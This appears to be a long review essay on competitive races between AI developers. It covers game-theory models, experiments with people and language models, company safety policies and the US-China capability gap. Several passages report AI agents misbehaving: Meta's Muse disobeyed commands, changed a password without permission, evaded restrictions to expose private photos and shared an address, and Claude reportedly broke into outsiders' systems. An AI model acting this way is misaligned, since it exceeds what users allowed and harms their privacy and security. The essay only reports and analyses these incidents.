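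They also argue that openness builds trust. This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safer, because the two papers are about different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival's next model is can make a company hurry, while knowing that the rival has kept its safety promises gives it less reason to hurry. An outside inspector could ideally report whether a company has kept its promises without revealing its model's capabilities. This would be difficult, since tests for dangerous abilities reveal a good deal about how capable a model is.

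### Companies that copy the successful

Real companies may not work out their best move, as these models assume they do. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead use evolutionary game theory, a method from biology, to model companies that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. They simulate 100 players, who race in pairs over many rounds. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and others take precautions at first and then copy their opponent's last move.

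Suppose the prize is large and close. A careless player works v times as fast as a careful one, but an accident costs it everything with probability r. Two careful players split the prize. Two careless players also split it, and they reach it v times sooner, so for each round of work they earn v(1 − r) times as much as the careful pair. The players as a group therefore do better by being careful if

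r > 1 − 1/v

Carefulness spreads only if it also pays the individual. A careful player gets half the prize against another careful player and nothing against a careless one. A careless player gets the whole prize against a careful player and half against another careless one, which is three times as much in total. Allowing for speed and accidents, carefulness spreads if 3v(1 − r) is less than 1, or

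r > 1 − 1/(3v)

If careless players work 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the players do better by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would do harm. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Above 78%, self-interest is enough to keep players careful.

That last conclusion depends on counting only what the players earn. If each accident harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the careless player, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 17%. For a catastrophe that harmed millions of people, the threshold would be close to zero.

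With more than two teams, carelessness spreads against everyone's interest over a wider range, and the safe range above it disappears. One careless team is enough to win the race, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

The result changes if the prize is very far off. Players then earn most of their money from ordinary products along the way, and careful strategies do well. Han and colleagues find cases in which a government should encourage more risk-taking, because the danger is small and players are too cautious. The right policy depends partly on how soon the race will end, and companies and governments disagree about that.

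*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) repeats the exercise with players who compete only against their neighbours in a network. Carelessness became much less common when a few players had many connections and most had few, but it hardly changed when every player had the same number. The paper suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential companies. But there are few leading AI companies and nearly all compete directly with one another, so they look more like the evenly connected networks, where carelessness hardly changed.

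### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game online for money. Each participant ran an imaginary technology company and competed against one other. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The round also paid each of them a small sum, in units worth two pence:

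| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth on there was a 20% chance that it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

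In a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. In the two riskier groups, players therefore earned far more if both were always safe, but each was strongly tempted to choose Unsafe occasionally. A player could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move against a rival who always chose Safe. Even with the 90% maximum, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carried a risk of only 10% and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

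Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The main analysis covers 338 people. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that participants were not behaving as the original model predicted.

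The rival's last move mattered most. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were more than twice as high, which fits the idea of a race to the bottom. The researchers found this pattern while exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed statistical model, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but the result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. In simpler versions of the model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. That may be because choosing Unsafe is how they got ahead. Earlier contest experiments reviewed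 in the paper give the idea some independent support, since people in them often took more risks when they had little chance of winning.

The experiment also can't show that rivalry itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group that developed the technology alone would have tested this. The prize was also worth only £2, far less than a chief executive stands to gain or lose.

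### Language models playing the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models as players, using the same two-player payoffs, prize and maximum risks as the human experiment. Seven models played in pairs, and their choices varied widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time in the same rounds.

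The models also responded differently to risk. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe over a whole race, with the human results for comparison (these leave out the first round):

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
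| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded more strongly to the level of risk than any of these, choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, although the theory predicts that it would. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because there were few races and the payoffs in each round also changed with group size.

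The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but the paper doesn't report results from the same test for them.

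When the prompt described a company's chief executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the language models' share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Their choices mostly reflect how each model responds to a particular prompt, so the human experiment is better evidence about competition, despite its faults.

### How realistic the assumptions are

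All these race models assume that safety work slows development, which is untrue of safety work that also improves the product. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that safety work speeds up development less than other uses of the same money. Under that assumption, rivalry threatens the safety work that doesn't earn back its cost, such as an extra month of testing before release.

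Carelessness can also slow a company down. For example, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks. If accidents often led to delays like this, cutting corners would save less time than it does in the models. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this possibility out.

The assumption of a single prize is more doubtful. AI companies have so far raced without a finish line, and several of them earn a lot of money at the same time. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race. A company with a small lead still has reason to hurry, but it can lose one round and win the next. In the first model's terms, enmity is lower, so even a modest lead lets a company put more effort into safety.

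Recursive self-improvement could change this by making it impossible for rivals to ever catch the leader. That outcome is uncertain, but a company that expects it has reason to act as if there were only one prize. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that at least one leading company takes the possibility seriously.

The models also differ in who suffers from an accident. In the human experiment, a setback hurts only the winner. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster ruins every team. If an accident instead ruined only the team that caused it, the runner-up would keep its 1 − e whatever happened to the leader, and would undercut the leader only if s − Δ was greater than 1 − e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could then choose safety of 0.6 instead of 0.2 without being undercut.

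The race is worse when a disaster would harm every team, because a team can't protect itself by dropping out. If the leader is reckless, the runner-up gains very little by letting it win, so it may as well take the risk itself. Anthropic's argument for staying among the leading companies is partly similar. That argument may be correct, but if several companies each think their rivals are reckless, they will all keep racing.

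### Evidence from vehicle inspection

Vehicle inspection is a real-world test of whether competition weakens safety checks. In many places, private garages decide whether a car's exhaust is clean enough for the road. Drivers want to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied this market in the United States, using 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which gave them a motive to be lenient. These findings are associations, so other differences between the areas could explain part of them. But the loss of customers is what one would expect to see if competition was the cause.

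In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin found similar evidence in Chile, where car inspectors began to misreport results as soon as they faced competition. When a single company handled all the inspections in an area, fewer cars passed, and emissions fell substantially and permanently. The service did not get worse, and companies still competed to become the area's only inspector.

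These findings support the claim that competition erodes safety when customers want leniency and other people bear the harm. These conditions fit the misuse of AI better than reliability, where competition can encourage safety, as in Tsoy's model of everyday accidents.

The comparison is closest for the auditors and evaluators who check AI companies. If a company can choose and pay its own auditor, an auditor that reports serious problems may lose the client to a more lenient one. The Chilean results suggest that it could help to have auditors compete for a government contract and let the government assign one to each company. The comparison is looser for AI companies, which sell products rather than certificates. Judging whether an AI model is safe is also much harder than measuring exhaust emissions.

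Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from reaching the market early, yet they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. Those pressures are weaker in the AI industry.

An industry can also try to regulate itself, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a scheme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose penalties. AI companies' promises to one another would probably also work better if a regulator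 could enforce them.

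## What companies have done to safety work under competitive pressure

If the race models are roughly right, companies will tend to take fewer precautions when rivals are close and more when they have a clear lead. Since 2024, AI companies have shortened safety tests, weakened promises and launched a product with known security faults. They have also held back products they could have sold. The evidence that a rival caused these decisions is good in a few cases and weak in the others.

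### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before it released the model in March 2023. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that competition with Google influenced the date. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

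The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that short safety tests had become normal. OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for them from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week. One of them said OpenAI should have been growing more cautious, not less.

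OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is plausible, since a company can run thousands of automated tests overnight, but some dangers take longer to find. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

City AM links the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. The timing fits, because OpenAI had few close rivals when it tested GPT-4. But it also had less experience testing such models then, which may be another reason those tests took longer. Competition is a likely cause, but much of the evidence comes from anonymous testers, who knew more about how much time they had than about why OpenAI shortened it.

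A company can also test less often for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Anthropic's first safety framework required a full round of tests every three months. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its latest round had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

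More recent evidence suggests that fast development can weaken testing even if nobody shortens it. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. Better evidence requires laboratory trials with people, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A company that waited for the results before every release would probably fall behind its rivals.

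### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A strict safety framework could require a company to hold back a model while a careless rival sold a similar one. At least three leading companies have allowed themselves exceptions for this situation.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it might lower its own requirements if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted the protections in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

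In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to stay more protective than the rival. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the same update. OpenAI's stated reason, that it would handle this risk through its rules for users, doesn't involve competitors.

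The argument for these clauses is that one more unprotected model adds little risk once a similar one is available. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a major biological attack by 2 percentage points. Anyone who wants help with an attack can already get it from that model, so removing the filters from a second, similar model might add only another 0.1 points. The second company's filters would then do little to reduce the risk, but they would still annoy its customers.

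The argument is sound only while the models are close substitutes and the rival stays careless. If the second model is better at some step of the work, or reaches many more people, it adds more risk than the company assumed. The rival might also fix its safeguards later, leaving the second company selling the dangerous model. If each company cites the other's conduct, neither has much reason to restore its filters first.

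A clause of this kind could also encourage caution, because a company gains less from being careless if it knows its rivals will do the same. The conditional players in the simulations by Han and colleagues behave similarly. But the threat works only on a company that would mind its rivals lowering their standards, and the most reckless company is the least likely to mind.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

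Anthropic's framework was for years the industry's best-known promise to stop AI development if safeguards were inadequate. The company announced in 2023 that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic would withdraw a model or delete its weights if the model needed the stricter safeguards the company called ASL-3 and neither they nor an adequate substitute were ready. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

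In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into force, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to protect against. Previously, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled ones. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, rather than from a few employees who might steal the model. This is reasonable, but the company relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it. Critics may suspect commercial pressure, though nothing in Anthropic's published explanation suggests it was responding to a rival.

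The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. More capable models will need stricter safeguards, but Anthropic now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

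In version 3, Anthropic promises to delay in particular circumstances involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or greatly speed up AI progress. The table compares these promises with the 2025 policy, using the wording of the latest version, 3.4, from July 2026 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)).

| Situation | 2025 policy if safeguards aren't ready | 2026 policy |
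|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Stop | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Stop | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close rival is careless | Stop, but Anthropic may lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell | Stop | Use its best judgement |

The last row matters most in practice because Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. The old policy required a reason to continue, but under the new one, any promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has evidence about its rivals. The third row describes the most dangerous case in the race models, a close contest with a careless opponent.

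After readers raised questions, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. It now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

Anthropic blames competition for its decision to ease its safety restrictions. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most capable models. Firstpost quotes the company as citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

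This is the clearest case of a company naming rivalry as a reason for weakening a promise, but Anthropic had other reasons too. It found that it couldn't tell for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made thresholds a poor basis for persuading other companies or governments to act. A single company may also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place by itself. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Even without competitors, Anthropic would still have had to choose between stopping for a long time and changing its policy.

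The company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It weakened the promise because it expected a careless rival to appear. That may be sensible planning, but it can also make rivals more careless, since they now have less reason to expect restraint from the company.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was at fault for this. In a comment on the post, a critic responds that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks that Anthropic has largely given up hard limits on releasing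 models, but prefers that it do so openly rather than silently.

The new policy also adds obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some cases. It must also set public safety goals and grade its own progress. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. These measures make it easier for the public to see that Anthropic is taking a risk, but they don't require it to stop.

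Anthropic's framework has been more successful as an example to other companies. Within a few months of its publication in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. This supports the idea of a race to the top. But the companies' frameworks also came to include escape clauses, so Anthropic's example may have led companies to write policies more than to accept limits.

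### Researchers who resigned

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which never received the compute the company had promised it. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research.

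Leike knew first-hand how OpenAI treated his team, and others have reported that the company refused the team compute, which supports his account. But he complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, which a company can do simply to make money, even without pressure from competitors. His move to Anthropic somewhat supports Amodei's claim that a reputation for safety helps attract researchers.

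Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, was more explicit about competition. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately replied to the reporter's questions, but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

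Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before he could claim his stock options, shortly before Anthropic's listing would have made them very valuable. That sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right about the companies' motives. The passages Huamani quotes describe a general race and don't identify a particular test or safeguard that either company gave up. Coxon had worked on pretraining, so he could see how fast the companies were moving but was perhaps less well placed to judge all of their safety work.

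David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. His departure is better evidence about the state of OpenAI's safety work than about how rivals affected it, because a culture can also break for other reasons, such as rapid growth or poor management.

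### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, and they were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The research group Epoch AI later judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software first. It released a model of the same class to the public in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

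Amodei says Anthropic lost a good part of its several-month lead by doing this, and that releasing the model to everyone would have made far more economic sense. Nobody outside the company can check how much it lost. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly that quarter, so the cost was additional growth it might have had. If an April release would have raised second-quarter revenue by 5%, Anthropic gave up more than $500 million.

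The true figure could be lower, because Anthropic was short of compute, and selling a new model to everyone would have taken chips from its other products. It could also be higher if the delay helped OpenAI catch up and win customers later in the year.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to delay releasing Mythos. If criminals had used it to attack hospitals or banks, the company could have faced lawsuits, new laws and a ruined reputation. A company can also still use an unreleased model in its own research, so holding back a release sets it back less in the race for capability than pausing training does.

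Still, the delay is strong evidence against the view that AI companies always release a model as soon as they can. It also fits Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which a leader can use part of its lead to take precautions. Anthropic waited when it believed it was months ahead, and it is much less certain that it would have waited if OpenAI had been a week behind.

### Meta delays an agent, then launches it

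Meta's Muse is an agent that can send emails, make purchases and book travel for its user. Meta could have released a version in April 2026 but spent several more months on security. *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, a *New York Times* investigation carried by The Indian Express, attributes the delay to tests with employees in which the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta added a second agent that monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for permission, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*.

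In August, an agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, began to gain popularity quickly. Zuckerberg, who feared falling behind, told his two senior AI executives that Muse was ready despite the risks, according to three people who knew about the meeting. Two of those people said the executives knew about recent problems, including a test in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on 8 September.

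Meta appears to have hurried the final preparations for launching its agent, Muse. Clubic's *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?* cites a report by 404 Media that engineers were still fixing serious flaws less than two weeks before the launch. One flaw could have let an ordinary user break out of the agent's isolated environment and search Meta's internal databases. In the week of the launch, an employee reported that Muse had got around its restrictions and exposed someone's private photos.

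Meta denies that it chose the release date because of pressure from Instinct, and points out that it delayed the agent for months. Vishal Shah, who runs its AI products, said the extra work had brought Muse up to "the minimum bar" for release. Both accounts could be partly true. The work probably made the agent safer, but several insiders say a competitor influenced when Meta ended the delay.

This is better evidence about competition than the shortened tests at OpenAI, because the sources describe a particular meeting and the reason given there, and the timing matches. However, the sources are anonymous and the company disputes their account.

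The case is also some evidence against Zuckerberg's argument that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions. Muse had more than 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users about a month after its launch, according to Infobae's *Mark Zuckerberg ordenó lanzar el asistente de IA de Meta* (2026). By then it had given a user's address to a stranger without permission, and a security researcher had shown how malicious software on a Mac could hijack it. Meta fixed that flaw within a day. Customers may reject careless companies after a bigger accident, but in the first month launching early seems to have mattered more to Muse's adoption than safety did.

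### Calvin and Amodei argue over Anthropic's record

In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that he thought were at odds with its claims about safety. A leaked draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had shared with Congress was the immediate cause. Amodei replied at length, and thezvi published much of the exchange.

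Four of Calvin's items concern speed. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had signed compute deals worth about $500 billion, was spending heavily on compute to speed up AI research, and had given Claude the lead on 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei considers these ordinary business and notes that they came before he called for the industry to slow down.

Calvin objected to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and to a separate compliance framework that he said had no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defends both on the grounds that the company needs flexibility.

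On the remaining three, Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have done better:

- It told Congress that incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems resulted from a misconfiguration rather than from misaligned goals, and later retreated from this.
- It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.
- Its draft law would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

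Amodei answered with his own list of safety measures that had lost Anthropic money or political support. It included delaying Mythos, backing California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and calling in June 2026 for the government to have the power to block releases. He also mentioned a public dispute with the US Department of War and the company's refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control.

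The least known item on his list, and perhaps the most informative, is Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. They are strict enough to block many legitimate questions from biologists, and competitors have used this to win customers by advertising more permissive models. Anthropic has kept the filters anyway. This is direct evidence, though from only one side, that rivals exploit a company's caution and that a company can resist the pressure at least for a while.

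thezvi accepts that the measures on Amodei's list were costly but believes that other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. He also welcomes the fact that Amodei answered in detail.

Both lists can be true. Calvin's examples mostly show that Anthropic is racing and wants freedom to continue, while Amodei's show that it sometimes makes sacrifices for safety as it races. Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's, but there is no common measure for comparing a delayed model with a weakened promise. Much depends on whether staying at the frontier gives Anthropic enough influence over the industry to justify the speed described in Calvin's first four items.

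### What such cases can show

The public doesn't see a fair sample of companies' decisions. Employees are more likely to talk to reporters about a rushed test than about one that went to plan, and companies like to publicise their sacrifices. Other decisions never become public, such as a test that was shortened in secret or a risky feature that a manager quietly dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic appear so often partly because their staff speak more freely and because they made more promises that they could later break.

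So the cases can't show how often companies cut precautions. Counting the good and bad examples would mostly measure what reaches the press.

Companies' motives are nearly always mixed. Anthropic protected both the public and its own reputation by delaying Mythos, and it adopted its new policy in response to rivals, weak regulation and the limits of its tests. The executives may not know which reason was decisive. They also have an interest in blaming competitors, since that is more comfortable than saying they wanted the money.

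Like the spending figures, these cases don't show what companies would have done without rivals. OpenAI might have automated and shortened its tests anyway. The Muse case comes closest to showing this, because one company faced the same decision about the same product before and after a competitor appeared. But Muse had also become safer in the meantime, so the competitor may have brought the launch forward by only a few weeks.

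Companies could fairly easily collect better evidence by recording how many days they tested each model, which tests they left unfinished, and when rivals released competing products. After a few dozen releases, researchers could check whether tests get shorter just after a rival launches a product, much as economists compared car inspectors who had many competitors with those who had few.

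## The argument that slowing down would let China win

China is the competitor that worries Washington most. Vice President JD Vance has said that if America paused AI development to work on safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Chuck Schumer, a leading Democrat, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote both men in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and argue that this reasoning is mistaken.

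The China argument holds that the United States must not slow AI development or burden it with safety rules, because China would then take the lead. It has four premises:

1. The American lead is small.
2. Slowing down, or adding safety rules, would use the lead up.
3. China is racing for the same prize.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents that slowing down would prevent.

The argument works only if all of its premises hold. If a safety rule delays America by only a few days, for example, it can stay ahead even if its lead is small and China is determined to catch up.

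### How far ahead American models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, and every model to reach the top of that index since 2023 has been American. In data up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it was about eight months behind the best American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Its hacking ability matched that of an Anthropic model from only four months earlier.

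Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, then seemed to close most of the gap. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that Kimi had overturned the conventional view that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

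A week after the release, the British and American governments published a less favorable result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code they chose on the target, for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi achieved it for none.

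Kimi's ranking on the site Artificial Analysis also fell from third in July to ninth by September, as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Reports that autumn differed just as much. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). On 27 November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

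### Why the measurements disagree

Much depends on which tests the evaluators choose. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
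| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The models look almost equal in mathematics because both get nearly everything right, so the better one can't score much higher. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, but they can't easily do this for the puzzles or the rewriting task, because those questions aren't public. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model appeared only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results.

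This is also why a gap of 3% can be misleading. Bloomberg's figure compares scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a single benchmark. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a similar figure, 2.7%, from Stanford's yearly AI report. Neither number measures how hard it is to gain the last few points or how long it takes.

To get from scores to months, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

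p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving. The lag is the time since American models were at DeepSeek's level.

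People can disagree even about that last step, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose American models scored 50 in January and 60 in June, and a Chinese model scores 55 in September. The Chinese model's lag is eight months if measured from the January model and three months if measured from the June model. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of five and a half months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines for this reason.

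Chinese models may also be good at fewer things than their scores suggest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* accepts that Z.ai's scores are real but says many companies, including American ones, buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Another reason may be distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects Kimi's poor hacking results with American accusations that its developer, Moonshot, distilled an Anthropic model. Distillation could explain those results if the Anthropic model refused to help with hacking, since there would have been few hacking answers to copy.

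Nearly all these comparisons use models that the public can buy. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models four months before it sold one to the public, so the gap between American and Chinese companies' best internal models may have been wider than the comparisons show. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though they have less reason to if they are trying to prove that they have caught up.

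The lead is probably between four and nine months. Epoch AI provides some support for the low end. It found that the best models with published weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. So the first premise is roughly right, if the lead is measured in months.

### The lead in computing power

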